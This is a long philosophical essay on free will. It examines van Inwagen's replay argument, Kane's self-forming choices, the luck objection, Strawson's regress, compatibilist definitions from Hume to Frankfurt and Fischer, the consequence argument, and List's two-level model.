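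If "random" means only "undetermined", then "every choice is either determined or random" is true by logic alone, just as "every number is either even or not even" is. But libertarians think some undetermined choices are free, so calling a choice random in this sense gives them no reason to think it is unfree.

If "random" instead means "not under anyone's control", everyone will agree that a random choice is unfree, but "every choice is either determined or random" is no longer trivial. It now means that nobody ever controls an undetermined choice, and that needs an argument. The slogan sounds like a proof because people accept it in its trivial sense and then draw a conclusion that follows only from the other sense. One can check for this by replacing "random" with its intended meaning wherever it occurs.

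This does not refute the sceptic, who can drop the word and argue directly that nobody controls an undetermined choice. Van Inwagen makes the most careful case for that claim, although it threatens his own position, since he believes in free will and thinks that determinism rules it out.

### The pulse in Jane's brain

Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, a chapter of his *Metaphysics*, returns to Jane at the moment when she will either tell John that she lied to him or stay silent. He supposes it is undetermined which she will do. As an illustration, he imagines a pulse of current travelling along a pathway in her brain towards a fork. If the pulse goes left she will confess, and if it goes right she will stay silent. Even a being who knew everything about her brain and the laws of physics, and could do any calculation, could say only that the pulse might go either way.

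Van Inwagen finds it very hard to see how it could be up to Jane which way the pulse goes. Nothing in the way things are just before the fork makes it go left or right, so whichever way it goes, that just happens. If Jane did something to make it go left, its going left would not be undetermined. His reasoning relies on a principle he calls plausible, that the outcome of a process is up to a person only if she can make either outcome inevitable. Nobody can make an outcome inevitable and also leave it undetermined, so if the principle is right, no undetermined outcome is up to anybody.

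The principle looks too strong. A good darts player whose arm has a slight, undetermined tremor can't guarantee that she will hit the bullseye, but when she does hit it, it isn't something that just happened to her. Control seems to come in degrees, and she can have some control without making the outcome inevitable. A defender of van Inwagen can reply that she controls her aim but the tremor is still not up to her. In Jane's case, he will say, the choice itself is undetermined, so Jane has nothing that corresponds to the player's aim.

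It is also odd for van Inwagen to write that Jane has no way to influence the pulse, as though she were separate from it. If the pulse's turning left *is* her deciding to confess, or part of it, then asking whether she can steer it is asking whether she can decide what to decide, and Locke showed that this question leads to an endless regress. Hobart tells of a German pastor who took his villagers to see their first locomotive and explained all its parts. They nodded, then asked him whether there was a horse inside. Hobart told the story against libertarians, who in his view put a second self inside the person to do the deciding. It works just as well against a critic who has a full account of Jane's deciding and still looks for a separate Jane who controls it.

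That reply removes one reason to think the pulse is out of her control, but it does not show that she controls it. An undetermined twitch of her eyelid would also be an event in Jane. A libertarian has to explain what makes the pulse a choice when the twitch is not.

Van Inwagen does not reject free will, although he admits that the concept may be contradictory. He says he cannot try to decide between two courses unless he believes both are possible for him. Suppose you are wondering whether to leave a room with a single door, and you hear a click that may have been the lock. You can still decide whether to get up and try the handle, but you can no longer try to decide whether to leave. A person who never believed that more than one course was open to her could never decide anything, and would not survive long.

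Van Inwagen recognizes that this shows at most that people need the belief, not that it is true. The example may not show even that, because a locked door makes your deliberation irrelevant to whether you leave, and determinism does not make deliberation irrelevant to what you do. As Hobart says of a smoker trying to quit, if tomorrow is determined, it is determined *through* his struggle, and a different struggle would have had a different result.

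### Rolling back the universe

In the same chapter, van Inwagen asks what would happen if God rolled history back to noon on 11 March 1893 and let it go forward again. If determinism is true, the same wars would follow in every detail every time. In his 2000 paper *Free Will Remains a Mystery*, he turned this test for determinism into an argument about undetermined choices. Peped quotes the main passage. Alice must either lie or tell the truth, and it is undetermined which she will do. God returns the universe a thousand times to exactly the state it was in before her choice. Alice lies in some replays and tells the truth in others. Van Inwagen thinks the proportion will almost certainly settle down to some value as the replays add up, say 30 percent lies and 70 percent truths.

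He then takes the simplest case, in which Alice tells the truth about half the time and lies the other half. After a hundred replays she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and after a thousand she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. (Each total is one more than the number of replays, presumably because it includes the original occasion.) By then, he says, anyone watching would be convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance. Other lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame give the last step. Whether Alice will lie in replay number 5,087 is surely random, and that replay starts from exactly the same state as the first occasion, so it was random on the first occasion too.

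Van Inwagen also uses this argument against people who say that the person herself causes the choice. In a 2004 version, Marie agent-causes the crucial event in her brain in 30 percent of the replays and does not in the other 70 percent. He thinks agent causation leaves the puzzle unsolved.

The philosopher Lara Buchak objects to the claim about proportions. The proportion of heads in a long run of coin tosses settles down because every toss has the same fixed probability of landing heads. Alice's choice is undetermined if the past and the laws of nature leave it open, but that doesn't imply that they give it any particular probability. If they don't, van Inwagen's watchers have no reason to expect the proportion to settle or to compare her choice to a coin toss.

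The possible results that Pruss (2022) lists suggest a further problem. After a great many replays, the proportion might have settled at some value between 0 and 1, Alice might have done the same thing every time, or the proportion might have kept changing. Van Inwagen thinks a settled proportion would look like chance. If Alice did the same thing every time, we would suspect that something was determining her choice, which an incompatibilist also counts against freedom. And a proportion that kept changing would hardly make her look more in control. But a test can't count against a claim on every possible result. By the rule about likelihood ratios, if some results would lower the odds that Alice is free, others would have to raise them. So the figures of 493 and 508 can't be what makes the story disturbing. It is disturbing because Alice could do either thing with everything about her the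 same, and we supposed that at the start.

### Ralph and the 50/50 choice

The philosopher Mark Balaguer welcomes the idea that a person's options can be about equally likely. His *Determinism and Its Relevance to the Free-Will Question* (2015) defines a torn decision as one in which a person has reasons for several options, feels torn about which is best, and chooses without resolving that feeling. The decision can be as trivial as eggs or cereal, or as serious as whether to take a good job in a bad city with a deadline tonight. He calls a torn decision wholly undetermined if, at the moment of choice, the options that feel tied really do have roughly equal probabilities, given the complete state of the world and the laws of nature. In addition, nothing apart from the person's conscious reasons and thought may significantly influence which option she picks.

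Balaguer's example is Ralph, who is torn between two options and chooses one. Suppose the decision was wholly undetermined. Ralph chose consciously and on purpose, and his reasons caused the choice without making it inevitable. Nothing outside his conscious reasons and thought pushed him one way, so the choosing itself settled the matter. As Balaguer puts it, Ralph did it and nothing made him do it. Balaguer thinks this is enough for the decision to be Ralph's and under his control. On his account, indeterminism rules out something that would have destroyed the control, such as a brain event that had nothing to do with Ralph's reasons and fixed the result, but it doesn't create the control.

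If God replayed Ralph's decision a hundred times, we should expect each option about fifty times. Balaguer says this does not show that somebody or something other than Ralph was choosing. Ralph was torn, so we should expect a split if the choice comes from him. If he picked the same option in all hundred replays, we would suspect that something he was unaware of was fixing the result, since by assumption his conscious reasons were not. Balaguer answers the objection that a probability of 0.5 makes the choice a matter of luck by saying that Ralph's own reasons made the probability 0.5.

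He allows that somebody might want a stronger kind of control, in which Ralph himself causes his choice in some special way, and he claims only that the weaker kind is worth having. Experiments would have to settle whether any torn decisions are undetermined in this way.

Balaguer's answer to van Inwagen's puzzle depends on taking the undetermined event to *be* the decision. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, argues that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish their undetermined actions from openly randomized outcomes, which nobody would call exercises of free will. Suppose an engineer puts a chip in Ralph's head that waits until he feels torn between two options and then triggers a decision for one or the other, depending on the decay of an atom. Ralph still decides consciously, and his reasons still explain why those two options were the candidates. Balaguer can reply that the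 chip is external to Ralph's reasons and thought, so the decision is not wholly undetermined in Balaguer's sense, and that seems right. But if an undetermined event in one of Ralph's own neurons settled the choice instead, it is harder to say why the decision should count as his, unless the event is the decision and not merely a trigger for it. Balaguer assumes that it is the decision, and I know of no way to check this by examining the neuron.

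### Trying to do both

Robert Kane gives a fuller account of undetermined choice. His theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, concerns occasions when a person believes she ought to do one thing and is tempted to do another. Tom may have been in this position in the taxi. Kane says that such a person makes an effort of will to resist the temptation, and that the strength of the effort is indeterminate, much as a particle in quantum mechanics may not have both an exact position and an exact momentum. The result of the effort is therefore undetermined. Kane calls these choices self-forming because they help to make the person what she later is.

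He compares them to a man who tries to shatter a glass tabletop by hitting it. Suppose it is undetermined whether the glass will break. If it does break, the man can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have, because he was trying to break it and he succeeded. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people can be responsible only for outcomes that were inevitable.

But the comparison covers only the choice to resist. If Tom was trying to be honest and kept the wallet, he failed at what he was trying to do, and we tend to blame failures on chance. So Kane later proposed that Tom tries to make the honest choice and the selfish one at the same time. Whichever he makes, he succeeds at something he was trying to do, for a reason of his own.

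The encyclopedia reports several objections. People often try to decide *whether* to do something, but it is unclear what it would be to try to decide *to* do it. Trying to make two obviously incompatible choices at once also seems irrational. Randolph Clarke and Alfred Mele have pressed a deeper difficulty. The man is responsible for the broken table because he was free in trying to break it, so Tom's two efforts must already be free if they are to make his choice free in the same way. Kane answers that earlier free choices have shaped the character from which the efforts come, but that can't be true of the efforts behind a person's earliest free choices. The tabletop example shows that a person can be responsible for the undetermined result of a free effort, but it doesn't explain where the effort's freedom comes from.

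### The luck objection

Critics can state the remaining worry without the word "random". Suppose Tom keeps the wallet, but until the moment of choice there was a chance he would hand it to the driver. Then in some possible world, exactly like the actual one until that moment, he hands it over. Tom's character, reasons and efforts are the same in both worlds, so nothing about him before the choice explains the difference. The critics conclude that the difference is a matter of luck and that Tom is not responsible for his choice.

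On Kane's account, Tom's two efforts explain how he succeeds whichever way he chooses, but both efforts are present in both worlds, so they don't explain why one succeeded and not the other. The objection applies even more strongly to Balaguer's Ralph, because his reasons were balanced. Kane has replied that two indeterminate efforts can't be exactly the same, so the two worlds are not exactly alike. Mele and Ishtiyaque Haji answer that the objection works just as well with worlds that are as similar as indeterminacy allows.

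Christopher Franklin argues that something about the person does account for the difference. Tom's desire for the money raised the probability that he would keep the wallet. If he had handed it over, his wish to do right would have explained that. This explanation works fairly well if the odds were nine to one. If they were even, Tom's desire for the money explains why he kept the wallet but does not seem to explain why he kept it *rather than* handing it over, since he had an equally strong reason to hand it over.

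The objection also has to assume that a person can't be responsible for a choice unless something explains why he made it rather than the other one. The word "luck" makes this assumption easy to overlook because it is ambiguous in the same way as "random". It can mean that nothing beforehand explains the difference between the two worlds, or that Tom had no control over the result. Tom knew the wallet was somebody else's and kept it because he wanted the money. That seems like good reason to blame him even if nothing explains why he didn't do otherwise.

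But saying this creates a problem for the libertarian, because all those grounds could be present even if the choice were determined. A compatibilist will ask what the indeterminism adds. The usual answer is the ability to do otherwise. Kane says that a person with an undetermined choice can exercise her control in either of two ways, while in a deterministic world she can exercise it in only one. The disagreement between the two sides seems to be largely about whether this gives her more control, or the same control with more possible outcomes.

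Some philosophers move the chance to an earlier stage. In a theory that Mele has developed, though he does not insist that it is true, it may be undetermined which considerations come to mind while Tom is thinking, such as the owner's face, and his judgment may then determine what he does. This makes the final choice look less like a coin toss, but nobody controls which thoughts occur to Tom, and the choice follows from them. An incompatibilist who objects to choices that follow from things outside a person's control should object to this one too.

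Mele also suggests that people's past choices influence how likely they are to choose well later, so an adult may be partly responsible for those odds. This traces responsibility back to small children's first free choices, where he thinks the luck objection is weak. If a little boy decides not to snatch his sister's toy, it is implausible that he deserves no credit at all just because he might have snatched it. This is a fair point, but a compatibilist would give him credit too, so it is not clear that his credit depends on the choice being undetermined.

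The objection is especially troublesome because libertarians tend to put free choices where a person's reasons don't clearly favor one option. Van Inwagen came to think that a person who sees clearly decisive reasons for one course cannot take the other. On his view, if you answer the telephone without wondering whether to, you could not have let it ring. Free choices, if there are any, occur only when a person deliberates and it isn't obvious which reasons should prevail, and those occasions are rare. So the choices that best express a person's character, like Hobart's man leaving the £1,000 on the table, are not free in van Inwagen's sense, and the free ones are those that the person's reasons do least to explain. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thanked him for a lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism, meaning that van Inwagen had shown it to be absurd.

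Van Inwagen thinks the consequence is tolerable because people can be responsible for what they can't now avoid if it results from their earlier free choices. A drunk driver can't swerve in time to miss a pedestrian, but he could have avoided driving drunk. A politician who can no longer refuse a safe bribe may have made himself that way by free choices in his youth. If so, people can be responsible for a great deal while choosing freely only now and then. But this responsibility must always trace back to a free choice, which the luck objection threatens.

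### Making oneself

Galen Strawson's argument does not rely on physics. Tom kept the wallet because of the way he is: he cared more about the money than about the owner. Strawson argues that to be truly responsible for keeping it, Tom would have to be truly responsible for being that way, at least in the mental respects that mattered. He would then need to have chosen, at some earlier time, to be that way, and to have made himself so. But he would have made that choice on the basis of preferences and principles he already had, and to be responsible for those, he would need to have chosen them too, on the basis of still earlier ones. This series has no first choice, but Tom's life had a beginning, so he cannot have made all the choices that true responsibility would require.

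This argument applies whether or not determinism is true. If an undetermined event caused some of Tom's preferences, he did not choose them either.

Strawson has a very strong kind of responsibility in mind. In *The Bounds of Freedom* he asks whether people are ever responsible "without qualification", so that they deserve praise or blame without qualification too, and he calls this the only really troublesome question about free will. Elsewhere he explains it as the kind of responsibility people would need for eternal reward in heaven or torment in hell to be a just return for what they did. He does not deny that people call other things free will. *Luck Swallows Everything* (1998) describes the compatibilist's kind, which he says even dogs have. A person has it if she has real options and is free to pick the one she prefers, however she came by her character.

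Hobart had considered the regress sixty years earlier and drawn the opposite lesson. To cause his original self, a man would have to exist before it, which is a contradiction, and Hobart saw nothing humiliating in being unable to do that. If we praised someone for making his own fine character, we would be praising the earlier character that made it. Hobart would say that Tom, though he did not make his character, did produce the act we blame him for. The earlier causes of his character don't change this, just as apple trees still bear apples even though the earth bears the trees.

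Hobart and Strawson agree that nobody can make himself from the ground up, but they disagree about whether responsibility requires it. The example of the stamp-collecting neuroscientist gives Strawson some support. If someone had implanted Tom's greed an hour before he got into the taxi, most of us would hesitate to blame him, so where a character came from does seem to matter sometimes. That is a difficulty for Hobart, who says that a character's origin "is another question". But the example shows only that some origins excuse people, not that every unchosen origin does, and a compatibilist can look for the difference between an implant and an upbringing.

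Kane instead denies that what a person does always follows from the way she already is, since a self-forming choice could have gone either way and partly makes her what she becomes. That would stop the regress if the choice is really hers, which is the point at issue in the luck objection. Mele's idea that responsibility builds up from small beginnings does not answer Strawson, who would say that the little boy was not responsible for his first good choice, because it came from a nature he did not choose, and that such choices cannot add up to responsibility.

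If Strawson's premises are true, no finite person could have free will defined as whatever makes people ultimately responsible, including for the character they act from. This is as close as the literature comes to a proof that free will is contradictory. But the argument counts against free will as a whole only if ultimate responsibility is what the term means, or is the only kind of responsibility worth arguing about, and the regress gives no reason to believe either. Similarly, the lack of a largest whole number does not show that there are no large numbers. Ines can accept every step of Strawson's argument and still say that Tom could have given the wallet to the driver, because she never claimed that he had made himself.

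## Definitions that allow choices to be caused

Ines says that Tom could have given the wallet to the driver, but she has not told Ruth what "could" means. Compatibilists have proposed several definitions on which a choice can be free even if its causes made it inevitable. Most of these definitions work well enough in ordinary cases, but they have trouble with people who act under a threat, have a phobia or an addiction, or act on a motive that someone else planted.

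### Acting as one wills

Hume's definition is close to Locke's, and as a formula it runs:

*A person acts freely if and only if she does what she wills, and would have refrained if she had willed to refrain.*

Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not act, as we choose. He called this "hypothetical liberty" and said that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has it. Like Schlick's later definition, Hume's is compatible with determinism.

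Hume reached his definition of liberty by elimination. Any definition, he said, must be consistent with "plain matter of fact" and with itself. Liberty cannot mean that actions have little connection with motives, because we predict one another's actions all the time. A prisoner with no money for a bribe, for example, would rather try to break through the walls than persuade the gaoler, because he expects the gaoler to refuse. Nor can liberty mean the absence of necessity, because that would be chance, which Hume thought did not exist. But requiring a definition to fit the facts makes the sceptic lose before the argument starts. Hume also overlooked a possibility that Kane and Balaguer later defended, that reasons can influence a choice without determining it.

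Hume's formula gives the right answer about chains but does less well when a robber points a gun at you and demands your wallet. You decide to hand it over, and if you had decided to keep it, you would have kept it, at least for a moment, so by the formula you acted freely. Hobbes accepted this kind of result, writing that a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink does it "very willingly". A compatibilist can add that we excuse you because giving in was reasonable, not because you were unfree.

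That reply doesn't help with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), in which a woman with psychosis acts on a hallucination. She does what she wants and nothing stops her, but hardly anyone would say she acts of her own free will. The problem is her wants, and Hume's formula sets no conditions on where wants come from or how they work.

### The ability to do otherwise, with an "if"

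Many compatibilists agree with Ines that a free person must have been able to do something else. Like Ayer, they define that ability with a conditional:

*A person could have done otherwise if and only if she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to.*

Campbell granted that this definition works for obstacles such as a broken leg. Under it, people in a deterministic world can also do many things they never choose to do. Van Inwagen, who rejects the definition, points out that by its standard he could stop writing his book and do a little dance, even if determinism is true and he was never going to choose to.

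Campbell objected that the "if" leaves out whether the liar could have *chosen* to tell the truth, and a case involving a phobia turns this objection into a counterexample. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She was not able to pick up the blond one, yet she would have if she had wanted to, since she could only have wanted to if she had been free of the phobia. Van Inwagen gives a starker case of a man in a coma who would get out of bed if he wanted to.

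An obvious repair is to require that she could also have chosen otherwise, meaning that she would have if she had desired to. But the phobia blocks the desire too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will points out that the new definition also fails for people with no phobia. Suppose you want to choose a film for the evening and also want to choose a book, and you choose the book. You could surely have chosen the film, but it isn't true that you would have chosen it if you had wanted to, because you did want to. Changing "desired" to "most strongly desired" helps only if people always choose what they most strongly desire, which is doubtful.

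More recent compatibilists look at what the ability to choose otherwise rests on. A sugar lump in a dry cupboard is soluble because of its structure, and we learn this by asking what would happen if that structure met water. Kadri Vihvelin and others treat this ability similarly, as a bundle of dispositions. They hold fixed whatever in the person underlies the dispositions and ask what she would do in a range of other circumstances. Danielle lacks the ability to pick up a blond dog because nothing in her would lead her to do it. Randolph Clarke replied with the case of Bob, who intends to wave to Cathy but has a momentary glitch in his brain that prevents him from even trying. Bob still has the general disposition to wave, but he couldn't wave on that occasion.

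In *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, Sekatskaya and Schurz try to block all these cases at once. They hold fixed every outside fact that mattered to what the person did, as well as her "personality frame", which consists of her abilities, character, settled values and any phobias. Only her passing desires may vary, and only in ways that fit the frame. She could have done otherwise if she does something else in some possible situation of that kind. By this definition, Danielle, Bob and the man in the coma could not have done otherwise. Tom probably could have returned the wallet, unless keeping other people's money is among his settled values.

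The definition handles the cases well, but to apply it we have to know which impulses belong in the frame. Sekatskaya and Schurz include the *irresistible* ones, and they regard it as an empirical question which ones those are. But an irresistible impulse is one that a person cannot resist, so the definition relies on "can", the word they set out to define.

### The consequence argument

These definitions let us vary a great deal when we ask what a person could have done. The main argument against them is that we may not vary the past or the laws of nature. Carl Ginet published a version in 1966, and van Inwagen developed it into the consequence argument. In outline, if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past. Neither is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

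The formal version uses the letter N. "N(p)" means that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true. The argument relies on two rules:

- Alpha: if p is necessarily true, then N(p).
- Beta: if N(p), and N(if p then q), then N(q).

Beta sounds right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a poker player with two pairs has no power over the fact that his opponent draws a straight flush, or over the fact that a straight flush beats two pairs, so he has no power over the fact that he loses the hand. Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were people, L the laws of nature, and K the statement that Tom keeps the wallet.

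1. Necessarily, if P₀ and L, then K. (This is what determinism implies.)
2. Necessarily, if P₀, then if L then K. (The same thing, rearranged.)
3. N(if P₀, then if L then K). (From 2, by Alpha.)
4. N(P₀). (Nobody has a choice about the distant past.)
5. N(if L then K). (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. N(L). (Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.)
7. N(K). (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

So if determinism is true, nobody, including Tom, ever had a choice about whether he kept the wallet. The argument works equally well with any other true statement about what somebody does in place of K.

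Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a fault in Beta. Suppose you could toss a coin but leave it in your pocket. You have no choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, because you can't make a coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta together then imply that you have no choice about the fact that it lands neither way, which is false, since you could have tossed it. Van Inwagen conceded the point and strengthened N. His *Metaphysics* describes "untouchable" facts, which nobody could do anything about, whatever they knew and however lucky they were. The fact that the coin doesn't land heads is not untouchable, because with luck you could have got heads, but facts about the distant past still seem to be untouchable.

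Michael Slote questioned Beta in a different way. He argued that we call something unavoidable when it bypasses a person's agency altogether, as Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon bypasses ours. The state of the world before there were people bypasses Tom's agency, but he kept the wallet as a result of his own deliberation. If Slote is right about the word, unavoidability need not carry over from that early state to what Tom did. Van Inwagen would answer that Tom's deliberation is itself a consequence of things he can do nothing about.

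The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1981 by distinguishing two claims. The strong claim is that Tom is able to break a law of nature, by an act that violates one or causes a violation, such as throwing a stone faster than light. Lewis agreed that nobody can do that. He accepted the weak claim, that Tom is able to do something such that, if he did it, some law would be broken. If determinism is true and Tom had handed over the wallet, something earlier must have gone differently, perhaps a few neurons firing that in fact did not. That small departure from the actual laws would have come before the act, and Tom would not have caused it. Lewis concluded that compatibilists need only the weak claim, so the argument gives them no reason to think that Tom could not have handed over the wallet.

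Other compatibilists make a corresponding claim about the past. If you were dancing on the French Riviera now, you would be richer than you are, because you would have needed the money to get there. It doesn't follow that dancing there would make you rich. Similarly, Tom may have been able to do something he would have done only if the past had been different, even though he had no power to change the past.

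Van Inwagen answered that even the weak claim implies that Tom is able to perform miracles. Beebee (2018) defends Lewis on this point in *Lewis’s response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, but thinks that Lewis's own view of laws makes his position vulnerable. Lewis held that laws are, roughly, the best summary of everything that happens. If laws only summarize events, including human acts, it is hard to explain why nobody could do something that the laws exclude.

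The entry on free will in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different difficulty. Danielle seems unable to pick up the blond puppy because she would do so only if she wanted to, and she can't make herself want to. But if determinism is true, Tom would hand over the wallet only if the past or the laws were different, and he can't make them different. Lewis has to explain why a missing condition makes Danielle unable to act but not Tom. His distinction doesn't explain this, so he needs a definition of ability. Beebee also thinks that Lewis's position needs a broadly conditional account of abilities, which incompatibilists tend to reject.

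Compatibilists and incompatibilists both have to say what must stay the same when we ask what somebody could have done. A parked car can still do a hundred miles an hour, but if its tank is empty, it is reasonable to say that it can't today. Incompatibilists think the whole past is like the empty tank, while compatibilists think most of it is like being parked. The consequence argument shows that Tom has no alternative in a deterministic world if the past and the laws of nature both stay fixed, but it doesn't show that they must stay fixed. Anyone who feels sure that both must stay fixed has a good reason to be an incompatibilist.

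### Having the will one wants

Harry Frankfurt thought that responsibility does not require being able to do otherwise. In his 1969 example, Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and can manipulate Jones into shooting him if Jones shows any sign of backing out. Jones never wavers and shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems as much to blame as if Black had not been there. Philosophers still argue over this case, but if it works, responsibility depends on how the action came about.

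In 1971 Frankfurt offered a definition of that kind. People have desires to do things, and they also have desires about their desires. A man on the sofa may wish that he wanted to go to the gym. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act her *will*, and gives this formula, more or less:

*A person acts of her own free will if and only if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by.*

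Frankfurt tested his definition on two addicts who both have an irresistible desire for a drug. The unwilling addict wants his desire to stay clean to determine what he does, but the craving is stronger, and he takes the drug against his will. A lecture page from Pomona College quotes Frankfurt as saying that this addict can call the craving "a force other than his own". The willing addict is glad of his craving and wants to act on it, so he takes the drug of his own free will even though he could not have refused it. A therapist who would like to feel a patient's craving to understand him, but has no wish to act on it, is in neither position. Frankfurt adds the wanton, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

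Frankfurt said that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will but that his will is *not free*, because the craving would have won even if he had hated it. To have a free will, in Frankfurt's sense, a person must be able to secure the will he wants, and the willing addict has the will he wants only by luck. This condition brings back something like the requirement that a person have alternatives. Frankfurt could accept that because he held that moral responsibility requires only acting of one's own free will.

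Gary Watson asked why desires about desires should have any special authority. You can be as estranged from one of them as from a craving, and appealing to a third level only raises the same question about that level. The formula also covers only how a person's desires fit together now, not how they came to fit. Suppose the drug damaged the addict's judgment and so made him glad to be an addict. He still has the will he wants, so by the formula he acts of his own free will, which looks like the wrong answer.

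### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer, who later worked with Mark Ravizza, looks instead at whether a person's conduct is sensitive to reasons:

*A person acts freely if and only if the process that actually produces her action would respond, in a suitable range of cases, to good reasons for acting differently.*

Fischer's definition concerns the process that produces an act (he calls it the "mechanism") rather than the person, because of cases like Jones's. Jones would have shot Smith whatever reasons he had, because Black would have made sure of it. But Jones's own deliberation produced the shot, and without Black that deliberation might well have reached a different result if a policeman had walked in. An addict's irresistible craving produces the same act despite nearly any reason against it. So Fischer can count Jones as free and the addict as unfree. He calls what Jones has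 guidance control and the ability to do otherwise regulative control, and he thinks only guidance control matters for responsibility. His definition is compatible with determinism because a process can respond differently to different reasons even if the reasons and the responses all have sufficient causes.

Suppose a neuroscientist implanted Tom's greed just before the taxi ride and left his reasoning intact. Tom would have returned the wallet if the driver had been watching, or if it had been a friend's. His deliberation responded to reasons, so by the formula he kept the wallet freely. Derk Pereboom and Alfred Mele have used cases like this against Fischer, and the cases apply to Frankfurt as well. A compatibilist must either say what makes the implant different from an ordinary deterministic past, or accept that the implanted Tom is free and to blame.

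Fischer and Ravizza took the first course. They require the process to be the person's own, which it becomes when, in growing up, she comes to see herself as a fair target for praise and blame because of how she acts. Tom has had no chance to do this with his new greed. The addition is sensible, because an ordinary greedy adult has had years to notice his greed and resist it, which seems relevant to blame. But a neuroscientist could implant the years of apparent reflection too. Some artificial history will probably always satisfy a definition based on a person's history, and the compatibilist will at some point have to say that the person is free anyway. That may be right, since it is hard to trust our intuitions about someone whose whole past is artificial.

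### List's two levels

Christian List, in a 2014 paper and a 2019 book, defends an unconditional ability to do otherwise. He argues that a person can have several possible courses of action even if physics allows only one future, because "possible" means different things in psychology and physics.

His model starts with a set S of possible physical states of the world. A physical history h assigns a state h(t) to each time t. Physics is deterministic when any two histories that are the same up to some time are the same throughout. List then sorts the physical states into groups that don't overlap, and each group is one *agent state*, such as being undecided about lunch. A function σ takes each physical state to its agent state. Many physical states can share an agent state, which philosophers call multiple realizability. But the agent state can't differ unless the physical state does, which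 they call supervenience. Applying σ to every state in a physical history gives an agent history. List's definition is then:

*A person can do otherwise at time t if and only if some other agent history is the same as hers up to t and differs from it afterwards.*

The smallest example has two histories. The physical states a1 and a2 differ in some detail of a brain, but both amount to the agent state "deciding".

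| Physical state now | Agent state now | Next physical state | Next agent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | deciding | b1 | hand raised |
| a2 | deciding | b2 | hand down |

Each physical state has exactly one successor, so this world is deterministic. The agent state "deciding" has two possible successors, so by List's definition, somebody who is deciding can raise her hand or keep it down.

List takes the right-hand columns seriously because psychology and decision theory need to refer to people's options to explain what they do. He thinks we should believe in whatever our best sciences can't do without, which is also why we believe in quarks. So he rejects what he calls the linking thesis, that if only one future is physically possible, only one course of action is ever possible for an agent. He thinks the consequence argument makes a category mistake by mixing what is physically possible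 with what is possible for an agent.

Critics have asked what "possible" means in the model. Suppose the actual physical state is a1, so the hand will go up. "Hand down" may be possible only in the sense that someone who knew the agent state, but not the physical state, couldn't rule it out. The open future would then be a matter of ignorance, like the colour of a card lying face down. Or the person may really have the power to keep her hand down. To use it, she would have to make a1 lead to b2, which determinism forbids, or make the state have been a2 all along, which means changing the past.

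Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, reach a similar conclusion. They imagine a video game in which the same scene on the screen could come from either of two states of the code, each leading to a different next scene. A player who learned which state the code was in would realize that she had no genuine alternative. They argue that List gets his alternatives only by not holding fixed all the facts about the past and the laws. In their view, older compatibilists did this openly, despite its drawbacks, and List gives no new reason for it. They also reject the charge of a category mistake. It makes sense to say that somebody has a choice about whether there is beer in the fridge, or an electron in a collider, so people can have choices about physical facts.

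A defender of List could say, like the older compatibilists, that if the hand had stayed down, the earlier state would have been a2, without anyone having changed the past. The model then gives a principled account of which past differences to ignore, namely those that make no difference to the person's psychology. This seems to be the best use for the model, but it faces the luck objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Only the fine detail of Tom's neurons would have determined which course he took.

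Determinism belongs to the language of physics and free will to the language of psychology and law. Nobody has worked out a translation between them, but the argument from a1 doesn't need one. It works for any function σ, as long as the physical state somehow settles the agent state. Only someone who doubts this condition can escape the argument, and List doesn't doubt it. Some critics draw the more radical conclusion that the question of whether determinism and free will are compatible isn't well-posed until someone supplies a translation, but this goes too far.

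Cyr and Gilley make the same objection to Ned Markosian, who defines a free act as one that the person herself causes. Agent causation is usually a libertarian idea, but Markosian thinks an act can be caused both by the person and by a chain of earlier events that made it inevitable. On his view, when someone asks Imran for the salt and he passes it, both Imran and the request cause the act. Cyr and Gilley reply that if the past and the laws of nature are fixed, passing the salt is still the only thing Imran can do, even if the act has two causes.

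### The charge of changing the subject

Many readers feel cheated when a compatibilist tells them only that they are free in some sense. Kant, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), called this kind of definition a "wretched subterfuge". He said that if freedom meant only that the causes of our acts are inside us, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a roasting device that moves by itself once wound up. In the same year, Reid's *On the Liberty of Moral Agents* defined liberty as an agent's power over "the determinations of his own will", which Hume's formula leaves out. William James, in an 1884 lecture, called compatibilism "a quagmire of evasion". He accepted that people are free in the compatibilist's senses, but said the agreeable word "freedom" hid the real issue, the factual question of whether the future is already fixed.

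The complaint is largely fair to Hume, who required any definition to fit the facts as he saw them and then claimed that everyone had always agreed. Kant's example of the turnspit, which turns by itself once wound up, also counts against the idea that an inner cause is enough for freedom. It is a much weaker objection to Frankfurt or Fischer, because a turnspit has no attitude toward what moves it and cannot respond to reasons.

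The history of these definitions is also evidence against the charge. If compatibilists were just giving an old word a new sense, they could have defined "able" by the formula and concluded that Danielle was able to pick up the blond puppy. Instead they gave up the formula, because they agreed with their opponents that she couldn't. They have treated the addict and the man in the coma the same way. People who revise a definition to fit cases that everyone recognizes are at least trying to describe the same thing as everyone else.

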